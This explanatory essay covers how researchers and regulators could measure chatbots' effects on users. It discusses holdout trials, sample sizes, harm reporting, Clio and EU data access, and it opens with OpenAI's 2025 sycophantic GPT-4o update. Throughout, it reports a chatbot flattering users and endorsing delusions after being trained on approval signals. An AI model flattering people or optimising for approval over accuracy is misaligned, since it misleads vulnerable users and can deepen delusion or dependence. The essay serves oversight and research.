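OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its replies on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct and safe, and adjusting the model to write more replies that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

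Before the release, automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who got the new version with the rest, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the automated and A/B test results. The testers hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and none of the pre-release tests tracked it.

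*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI chose the update, known internally as HH, from a handful of finalists because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

Choosing a winner this way can make a chatbot more flattering even if nobody intends it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the process to training, since the company keeps a change if more users return and discards it otherwise. Suppose flattery and return rate are normally distributed across versions, with a correlation of 0.5. Among five finalists, the one with the highest return rate will on average be about 0.6 SD more flattering than a typical finalist.

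OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

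Users' complaints had exposed the sudden jump in flattery within two days, but complaints may not reveal smaller increases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same of "the last couple of" updates. Users had raised much less alarm about that earlier, smaller increase. OpenAI could have compared the March version with one from the previous autumn if it had kept a random group of users on the older version.

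OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates. By August it was measuring sycophancy in live A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October OpenAI added automated tests for replies that encourage emotional reliance.

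These are much better measures than approval, but they still describe only what the chatbot writes.

### Four ways to create a comparison group

In a **holdout**, a company keeps a random group of users on an old version, or without a new feature, for months or years. Facebook has done this with advertising since 2013. When someone joins, a formula converts their user ID into an effectively random number, which is used to permanently assign 0.5% of users to a group that sees no ads in the news feed. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people and says Meta keeps it to learn when ads start to damage the product.

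In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used the holdout to estimate how much ads bother people. They offered 53,083 users various sums to leave Facebook for a month and told them that some of the offers would be real. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, which is not a significant difference. The study could reliably detect only gaps larger than $3.18, or about 10% of Facebook's value to the user. Even a nine-year holdout can miss a modest effect if researchers have to measure the outcome with a survey. People without ads were also more likely to complete the survey after seeing the invitation (3.1%, compared with 2.4%), so the two groups of respondents may have been less comparable than the original groups.

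No major chatbot company appears to have published a holdout of this length that tracked mental health or skills. Shorter tests show that companies can withhold AI tools at random. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Microsoft and 66 large firms gave Copilot, an AI assistant, to a random group of workers and withheld it from the others for six months. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer that gave a service chatbot to two-thirds of the customers in its trial, while the rest got pre-programmed replies. But the Copilot trial measured how people worked, and the retailer measured sales.

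A company can also **delay a release by region**. Suppose it plans to launch a companion feature in 40 regions and draws lots for the order. Six months later, 20 regions have the feature and 20 are still waiting, and researchers can compare hospital admissions and exam results between the two groups. The researchers don't need to know who used the feature, because those records cover everyone. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a similar experiment in which eBay stopped its Google search ads in some cities and continued them in others. Chatbots are harder to confine to a region, since people can hide their location or use a different chatbot.

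**Encouragement** is useful when researchers can't control who uses a chatbot. They offer a random half of the participants a free subscription, or pay them to stop, and then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If the offer affects people only by changing whether they use the chatbot, the same division applies as in the covert persuasion trial:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who use it

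Suppose 60% of students who get the offer use the chatbot, compared with 50% of those who don't, and average loneliness differs by 0.006 SD between the two groups. The effect on the students whose chatbot use changed because of the offer is 0.006 ÷ 0.10 = 0.06 SD. This estimate applies only to those students, and it would be wrong if the offer itself cheered people up. Paying people to stop using the chatbot might do that, so the comparison group should get the same money.

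The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues shows how to strengthen encouragement. They recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI, and balanced the groups by how heavily and how long people had used ChatGPT. They also checked participants' lists of recent conversations and recorded the date of anyone's first lapse.

Researchers can detect some spillovers by **randomizing whole schools or towns**. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users saw a message about voting and could share that they had voted. The message produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. An analysis of the direct effect alone would have found only about 18% of these votes.

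If every pupil in a randomly chosen school gets a chatbot, the results include effects between pupils, such as what happens when a lonely pupil's friends are busy with chatbots too. Researchers can measure this spillover separately by varying the share of pupils with access, then comparing pupils without a chatbot in a school where half have one with pupils in a school where nobody does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to experiments that have randomized Reddit communities and municipalities, and to a continuing trial on teenagers' mental health. Even randomizing whole towns would miss some spillovers, because people in different towns read the same national news and websites.

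The designs suit different effects:

| Design | Homogenization | Delusional spirals | Emotional dependence | Skill loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout of a version or feature | Direct effect only | With millions of users and health records | Yes | Yes, with unaided tests |
| Delay by region | Yes, with local spillovers | Large effects, with hospital records | Where regional surveys exist | Where regular exams exist |
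| Encouragement | Direct effect only | No, too few cases | Yes | Yes, with unaided tests |
| Whole schools or towns | Yes, with local spillovers | No, too few cases | Yes, with local spillovers | Yes, with unaided tests |

### How many people each design needs

The formula for the number of students in each round of a skill survey also gives the number of people in each group of a trial. For a difference of *d* standard deviations, it comes to

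*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 SD, like two weeks without chatbots on loneliness | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD, like six weeks without Facebook on mood | 4,400 |
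| 0.034 SD, like eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 |
| 0.06 SD, when encouragement changes use by 10 percentage points | 440,000 |
| A 20% rise in a harm that affects 27 people per 100,000 a year | 1.6 million, for a year |
| The same rise, when encouragement changes use by 10 points | 160 million, for a year |

Academics can manage the studies in the first three rows. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Two groups of 6,000 would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 SD.

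Weak encouragement dilutes the effect, so a trial needs more people to detect it. If only one person in ten changes their behavior, an effect of 0.06 SD on that person moves the group's average by 0.006 SD. Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many people. The effect is also diluted when people don't use a product they have access to. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that on average only 38% of the workers who got a Copilot license used it in a given week. If Copilot affected only those workers, a trial would need about seven times as many people (1 ÷ 0.38²) as one in which everybody used it.

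For the rare harm, whose base rate is close to the rate of first psychoses, detecting an effect depends on the number of cases. With 1.6 million people per group, researchers would expect 432 cases in a year without the exposure and 518 with it. Chance typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 31, so researchers could usually detect a true gap of 86. With 100,000 people per group, they would expect 27 cases and 32, a difference that chance could easily produce.

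A group of 1.6 million is 0.13% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and Facebook's advertising holdout is nine times as large. A big company could therefore run such a test, but it would need to know who became ill, and ChatGPT's logs don't include hospital records. The company could instead count signs of psychosis in chats. Detecting a 20% rise from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of users a week would require about 620,000 people per group for one week. However, a warmer model might raise that count without harming anyone.

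Some designs need fewer people. If the comparison group is very large, as it would be for a small holdout from ChatGPT, its chance variation hardly matters, so the holdout can be about half the usual size. Researchers could also recruit people at higher risk. If the base rate were 270 per 100,000, about 160,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 20% rise.

Randomizing schools has the opposite effect, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. The number of pupils rises by a factor of

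1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of pupils tested per school and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and ρ = 0.02, the factor is about 5. Detecting 0.06 SD then takes about 22,000 pupils, or 109 schools, in each group. Testing more pupils per school helps only a little, since even with unlimited pupils the trial would need 87 schools per group.

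### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A company that releases a new model every few months won't wait five years to measure the last one's effects on people, so it uses surrogate outcomes, which are early measures that stand in for later ones. For example, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

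*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about surrogates at a workshop. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, and the companies extrapolate from the results. This usually works for business decisions. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months.

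Reversals do happen, and the experts thought they were more likely when a company changes how it treats the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Activity up after one month | Activity down after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
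| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

Sycophancy might follow the same pattern as clickbait, since both please people immediately and may disappoint them later. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested lost most of their extra appeal within a month. But effects can also grow. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly varied a chatbot's persona for 9,586 new users of an AI platform while keeping the underlying model the same. The persona's effect on how many sessions people had became stronger over time, which a test of only the first session would have missed.

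A surrogate can fail even if it has predicted the later outcome well in the past. Suppose that earlier updates raised users' approval by making answers more accurate, and that each extra percentage point of approval went with half a point more satisfaction a year later. Now a flattering update raises approval by 4 points. The company predicts a gain of 2 points in satisfaction. But flattery also leads people into bad decisions, which costs 3 points, so satisfaction actually falls by 1. In general,

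late effect = *b* × early effect + effect by other routes

where *b* is how much the late outcome changes when the early one rises by a point. The surrogate can't measure the last term. Past experiments may not reveal the problem either, because platforms tend to stop obviously bad tests early. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, this leaves less evidence about the long-run effects of harmful changes than of good ones.

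A bigger difficulty for chatbots is that all the later results in the table measure how much people use a product, and someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot will keep coming back. A company could predict its return rate five years ahead perfectly and still mistake dependence for satisfaction. The Facebook holdout shows that use and value can diverge. The slides for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* report that people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, but valued it about as much.

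Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, recommend combining chat logs with established questionnaires, repeated over time, on subjects such as attachment and well-being. They warn that software that estimates people's scores from what they type only weakly approximates them. For skill loss, the equivalent would be a test taken without AI help every few months. Companies could then check which early measures predict these outcomes, but only if they run at least some experiments for a long time.

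Long experiments have a weakness, which is that the product keeps changing. Facebook's emergency measures changed what the control group saw in the 2020 feed experiment, and a chatbot might go through several models in a year. If the company keeps updating one group's chatbot and freezes the other's, the final difference between the groups reflects all the updates combined. The public may want to know that combined effect, but it doesn't show which update was responsible. To find out, the company would need a new, smaller holdout at each release.

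### Objections to experimenting on users

The objection that a holdout **denies people a useful product** is strong against keeping anyone off all chatbots for a year, but most of these designs withhold much less. People in a version holdout still have the previous model. In a regional release, everyone gets the feature eventually, and companies often stage their releases anyway. The firms in Microsoft's Copilot study could buy only a few licenses at the time, so assigning them by lottery didn't reduce the number of workers who got one. A company should still set a rule in advance for ending the holdout if the new version proves clearly better, and should give urgent safety fixes to everyone at once.

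**Exposing people to a suspect product** is harder to justify. Once OpenAI knew that its April update was sycophantic, it could not have defended keeping 1.6 million people on it for a year to count cases of psychosis. But a company can learn much the same thing by testing an improvement. It can give a random group a less flattering version than the current one and see whether fewer of them come to harm.

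Before a release, when nobody knows whether a version is harmful, the realistic alternative to a small test is often a large release. OpenAI gave its update to all its users within two days. If it had started with a random 1% for a week, about 5 million of its 500 million weekly users would have been exposed, and they may not have agreed to the risk. Asking for volunteers and randomizing among them would solve this but make the test less realistic. Mitchell and colleagues note that volunteers differ from other users, and that people who know researchers are watching may use a chatbot differently.

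**Users can switch to rivals**, which dilutes the effect a holdout measures. The workers without Copilot, for example, could use ChatGPT. If 70% of a holdout group used an equivalent product elsewhere, the experiment would need 11 times as many people. Researchers can ask both groups what else they use, but dropping the people who switched would undo the randomization. They should also follow up people who stop using the product, since users who dislike a blunter chatbot may be the first to leave. The diluted result correctly estimates the effect of one company's decision when its competitors don't change, but it would understate the effect of a rule that applied to all of them.

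The objection that **companies would be testing themselves** is the most serious, because only they can run the largest experiments. Their commercial goals also affect what they measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, two months after OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

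The Facebook advertising study shows how closely researchers can be tied to the company they study. Four of its seven researchers worked at Meta, another had worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. No ethics board reviewed the study. Its conclusion, that ads do users little harm, suits Meta. None of this makes the result wrong, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclosed all of it and registered their survey in advance. But nobody could repeat the experiment without Meta's cooperation.

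A company could make its tests more credible by publishing, before a test begins, the outcomes it will measure, how long the test will run and the smallest effect that would change its decision. It could also give outside statisticians each participant's group assignment, with names removed, before anyone sees the results. Outsiders would also need a say in which versions are compared. Otherwise the company could compare a flattering model with an even more flattering one and accurately report that the first did better.

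## Monitoring and access to company data

A holdout can miss a problem its designers didn't plan to measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in April 2025. Drug trials can also miss problems, because they are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Similar monitoring of chatbots would need several kinds of records, and companies control some of the most useful ones.

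### Records to have ready before a release

Researchers need a dated public record of changes to each chatbot's model, system prompt, memory and safety filters, including the share of users who had each change on each day. OpenAI already publishes release notes, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model in some of the chats they studied. Companies could prevent this problem by labeling every reply in an exported chat with the version that produced it.

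They also need measurements of people from before the change. A standing panel, a representative group of people who answer the same questions every few months, would provide these. Its members would answer questions about loneliness, sleep, beliefs and what they use chatbots for, and take some tests without AI. Italy had no such panel when it blocked ChatGPT.

Earlier answers also make comparisons more precise. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after, adjusting for the earlier scores multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

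Panel members still choose their own chatbots, so confounding remains unless researchers use the panel to run a trial or study a sudden change. A panel is also too small to study rare harms. Among 20,000 adults at average risk, only about five would develop a first psychosis in a year.

### Reports of harm, and what a ratio of 4 means

Drug regulators rely on reports to detect rare harms. Under Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which dates from 1964, doctors and patients can report any suspected side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it. A similar form for chatbots could record the version, the dates and hours of use, the patient's sleep, and any drugs or earlier illness. Clinicians would have to start routinely asking patients about chatbots, which the Danish clinicians did not do.

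Regulators don't know how many side effects go unreported, so they compare the mix of reports on one drug with the mix on others. The proportional reporting ratio is

ratio = share of this product's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a chatbot's new version attracts 2,000 reports, of which 40 mention delusions. The other versions attract 10,000 reports, of which 50 do. The ratio is

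(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 10,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug-safety researchers often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the result.

The ratio is a warning but doesn't prove that the new version causes delusions, because it depends on who sent in reports. If a news story about the new version and delusions had prompted 30 of the 40 reports, the ratio without them would be (10 ÷ 1,970) ÷ 0.5%, or about 1. People prone to delusions might also prefer the new version.

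The ratio can rise because a product has improved. Suppose the new version has 400 million users and the other versions have 500 million in total. Each group produces one delusion report per 10 million users, and the ratio is 4 only because users of the new version complain less about everything else. Drug regulators often lack good figures on how many people took a drug, but a chatbot company knows how many people used each version and could publish those numbers alongside its record of changes.

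This method can also miss an increase in harm. If a new version doubled every kind of harm, the mix of reports would stay the same and the ratio would be 1. The method is also of little use for detecting homogenization, because people are unlikely to report that their essays now resemble other people's.

Once monitoring flags a possible problem, a company can check whether it is more common among users of the new version than in a holdout group kept on the old one. Without a holdout, investigators would have to rely on the logs and on whether reports decline after the company withdraws the new version.

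### Clio

Companies can look for problems that nobody has reported by analyzing conversations in bulk. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this without having staff read people's chats:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and summarizes features of each, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
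3. Claude gives each cluster a title and description, and the system drops clusters that contain too few people or conversations.
4. Claude checks the descriptions for private information and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Anthropic later used it in a study of about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% of them as emotional. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the conversations.

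Clio's main advantage over a classifier is that it can reveal patterns nobody has thought to search for, while a classifier finds only what it was built to detect. Clio might group the man who sees codes in licence plates with mostly puzzle fans, in a cluster called "finding hidden patterns in everyday numbers". If that cluster tripled in size the week after an update, Anthropic would know where to look.

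The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it can hide the rarest harms. If a new kind of harm appeared in 20 of a million conversations, the system might drop it at the third step. Clio also groups conversations rather than people, so its clusters don't show whether one person is getting worse over several months. Claude's errors in the first step carry through to the later steps, as they do with any classifier.

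Outsiders see only the results that Anthropic publishes. The company could accept questions from them, run the analysis itself, and commit in advance to publishing the answers.

### Data donation

Users can export their chats and donate them to researchers without going through the company. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. In some projects, software on the donor's own computer extracts the relevant parts and shows them to the donor, who then decides whether to send them. Researchers can also ask donors about their health and relationships, which a company's logs don't cover. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) calls data donation an untapped resource that could supplement the slow official routes.

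Rates estimated from donated chat logs can be misleading because users who have had a delusional conversation may be more or less likely to donate than other users. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users have had such a conversation, a true rate of 1%, and 5% of the other users donate their logs. If 10% of the 1,000 donate because they want someone to investigate, the rate among donors is about 2%. If only 1% donate because the rest are ashamed, it is about 0.2%.

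Asking members of a standing panel to donate their chat exports would help, because researchers would already know something about those who refused. The exports would still not include chats that people had deleted.

### Why tests of a chatbot's behavior are only proxies

Many researchers test chatbots without studying their users. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that spent years working on the harms of social media, says such tests measure only proxies for harm. Dependence and delusion happen in people, so measuring them directly requires tracking people's emotions, behavior and chatbot use over time, which is expensive. Evaluators instead measure what they can easily observe, such as how sycophantic or humanlike the replies are. The Center thinks these traits are indirectly linked to harm, and that the tests may miss other harms entirely.

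The proxy can mislead, as an invented example shows. Version A endorses a delusion in 2% of a vulnerable user's conversations, and version B does so in 1%. But the user enjoys talking to B more and has 30 conversations a month with it instead of 10. Expected endorsements rise from 0.2 a month to 0.3, even though B would score as safer on any test of the two models.

The tests also have technical problems. Many score a single reply, while a delusional spiral may take hundreds. In longer tests, either another model plays the user or the evaluators send a fixed script. The chatbot can't influence a scripted user, whose messages are written in advance. A separate model usually does the scoring, and such judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. Evaluators also usually test a model through its developer interface, without the system prompt and other features that ordinary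 users get. According to the Center, Character.AI offers researchers no such interface.

The tests are still useful. A company can run one overnight, before anyone has used the new version, and no study of people is that fast. But checking the scores against how people fare requires data on users.

### What the EU's designation of ChatGPT covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outside researchers a legal right to request such data from very large services. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service covered by these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It is classed as a "very large online search engine", the category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

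*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since put the number at 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count people who used search, so they don't show how many Europeans use ChatGPT for conversation.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists among them assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Delusions and emotional dependence fit this list easily, but skill loss among adults is harder to fit, and a researcher studying homogenization would probably have to present it as a risk to public debate.

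Nobody yet knows whether the duties cover ordinary chat. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the designation may not cover most conversations. The rules should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two.

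Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways to read the law. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests a narrow reading that would exclude chat. But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to the designated service, and chat could count as one. A practical argument also supports the broader reading. If the same model writes the search answers and the chat replies, an update that makes it more flattering affects both.

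For research on chatbots' social effects, whether the designation covers chat matters more than any of its other details. Delusional spirals rarely develop during simple searches for information. If chat is outside the rules, researchers could study which websites ChatGPT cites but might get no data on emotional dependence.

### Two kinds of access under Article 40

Article 40(4) of the DSA covers internal data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the service has its EU base makes the decision. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

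- belong to a research organization
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need the data and the period requested
- use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or efforts to reduce them
- publish their results free of charge

If the regulator approves a request, it orders the company to provide the data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including individual users' engagement histories, changelogs for moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests on new features. The A/B test results could be the most valuable for studying chatbots. If these rules had covered OpenAI in 2025, researchers could have requested the results of the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update.

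Article 40(4) applies only to existing data. It doesn't let researchers require a company to run an experiment or to survey its users about loneliness. If OpenAI has never measured an outcome, it can truthfully say it has no data on it.

The process is also slow compared with how often new models come out. The regulator has 80 working days (16 weeks) to decide and can extend that deadline. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, shows that the company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to respond. If the company still disagrees, it can propose mediation, which has time limits that add up to 65 working days. Without an extension, a request that took the maximum time at every step would take about 33 weeks, plus the time the company gets to deliver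 the data.

Article 40(12) covers data that are already public in a service's interface. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need to belong to a university, so nonprofits qualify. Social networks have a lot of this data because posts are public. ChatGPT conversations are private unless a user shares them, so Article 40(12) will probably yield little about how people use ChatGPT.

Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán can demand data to check whether OpenAI is complying with the law, and can make it explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. They may use the data only for supervision.

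Both routes apply only to designated services. A companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU is exempt, even if those users are strongly attached to it.

### The first requests to other platforms

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content. They were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. The Irish regulator did not accept that they were university researchers, because their proof was not in one of its official languages. They now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

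By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Nobody had obtained any data by then, a Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still approved none of the applications by 16 September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk given that day by Katrin Weller, a specialist in research data (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bruns also noted that the catalogues in which companies describe their data were "highly superficial".

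Vermeulen and Lemoine had written twelve days earlier that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had only applied for access.

Access to public data has been patchy too. Scott and Seiling report that Meta's application form has 53 questions, while X's has 11 required fields. Companies decide most applications within one or two months, but some decisions have taken more than 200 days. Researchers who do get data often find them incomplete or inaccurate. Companies face some pressure, since the Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in cases involving access to public data.

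Given this record, vetted researchers are unlikely to have ChatGPT data before late 2027. The first applicants will be able to learn from rejected applications for other data.

### What US measures yield

US rules on companion chatbots focus on protecting users, and they produce much less data.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information, and the office must post the data online.

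These counts will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's weekly estimates. If the public took a higher count as a sign of danger, an operator whose detector caught more of the real cases would look worse. California could fix much of this by also requiring operators to report their number of users and their detectors' error rates.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't require operators to report any data, so it doesn't directly help researchers.

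In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The questions cover how the companies measure and monitor harm, especially to children, and how they make money from engagement. The answers could reveal far more than California's counts, but they go to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets in anything it publishes. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

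| Measure | Data | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 40(4) | Internal data needed for an approved project | Vetted researchers, who must publish their results |
| EU, Article 40(12) | Data already public in the interface | Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits |
| California, SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | A state office, which posts them online |
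| New York, companion law | None routinely | The attorney general, through investigations |
| FTC inquiry | Seven companies' answers on testing, monitoring and revenue | The FTC, which decides what to publish within legal limits |

None of these measures would give outsiders a dated record of model changes, or randomized data on users' health.

### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and removing names often doesn't hide who they are. A chat that mentions a rare illness, a divorce and a job at the only school in a small town could identify its author to people who live there. This is a serious objection to giving researchers copies of millions of conversations, and the available safeguards all have drawbacks.

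In a clean room, which EU law calls a secure processing environment, researchers can analyze data but can't copy it off the system. The Delegated Regulation requires the operator to give each researcher an individual login, record who accesses what, and supply enough computing power for the project. Researchers can do detailed work there, such as following one user over time. But they can still see sensitive material, and other scientists can't easily check their results.

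Aggregation means releasing only totals, and a company can add random noise to them so that nobody can infer whether a particular person is included. In differential privacy, a standard form of this method, the noise typically moves a count by about 1.4 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, that is about 14 people, which makes no practical difference to an estimate of 560,000 users with signs of psychosis but would obscure a cluster of ten cases. Totals therefore work well for studying common effects but are poorly suited to rare severe harms.

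Consent respects users most, but it brings back the selection problem of data donation.

Health records need a further safeguard to keep the company from learning who has been in hospital, and the hospital from learning what its patients type. A trusted third party could match coded identities from both and release only the rates of illness for each version of the chatbot.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to most of this research. To compare two versions of a model, researchers need to know which users had each version and what happened to those users, but they don't need the model's weights or training data. Under the Delegated Regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions. In the talk that Bruns recorded, Weller pointed out that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while selling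 the same data to customers.

Companies have a better case against vague requests. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions" with no clear purpose, while researchers warn that they can't specify which data would reveal a risk nobody has identified yet. Regulators could approve such requests in two stages, giving researchers totals with noise added first, and detailed data only if the totals suggest a risk.

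### Acting on minimum viable evidence

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025) that research on technology is too slow to hold companies to account. They propose that policymakers act on "minimum viable evidence" and accept less evidence when a company obstructs research.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a companion feature seriously harms teenagers. Restricting it would do 3 units of good if it is harmful and 2 units of damage if it isn't, because teenagers would lose something useful. If *p* is the probability of harm, the restriction is worthwhile when

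3 × *p* > 2 × (1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above 40%. At 30%, the regulator should wait.

Now suppose the company refuses to release its test results. If companies with harmful features refuse 80% of the time and companies with harmless ones refuse 40% of the time, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of harm double from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46%, and the restriction becomes worthwhile. But if nearly every company refuses, perhaps because lawyers always advise it, the ratio is close to 1 and the refusal barely changes the odds.

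Even then, incentives are another reason to set a lower threshold for companies that obstruct research. If regulators always wait for proof, a company with something to hide gains by obstructing. Meta stopped Project Mercury without publishing it, which shows why people worry about this. A lower threshold would remove that gain. But restricting the feature at 30% would on average do 0.5 units more harm than good (0.9 − 1.4), so the threat is worth making only if it persuades enough companies to cooperate.

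The main objection is that weak evidence can lead to harmful rules. Limiting chatbot use because heavy users are lonelier could make people lonelier, as in the invented loneliness trial. In a disputed example from medicine, US regulators ordered a warning in 2004 that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Prescriptions fell, and Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded in a 2024 *Health Affairs* review that fewer young people got care and more died by suicide. The review relied on trends over time, which could have other causes. But the warning was based on randomized trials, which are much better evidence than anyone has on companion chatbots and teenagers.

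The objection is strongest against bans and weakens as rules burden users less. Regulators could require a company to publish its A/B tests even with very little evidence of harm, because the requirement would do little damage if the chatbot turned out to be harmless. They would need more evidence to limit a feature, and more still to take it away from people who rely on it.

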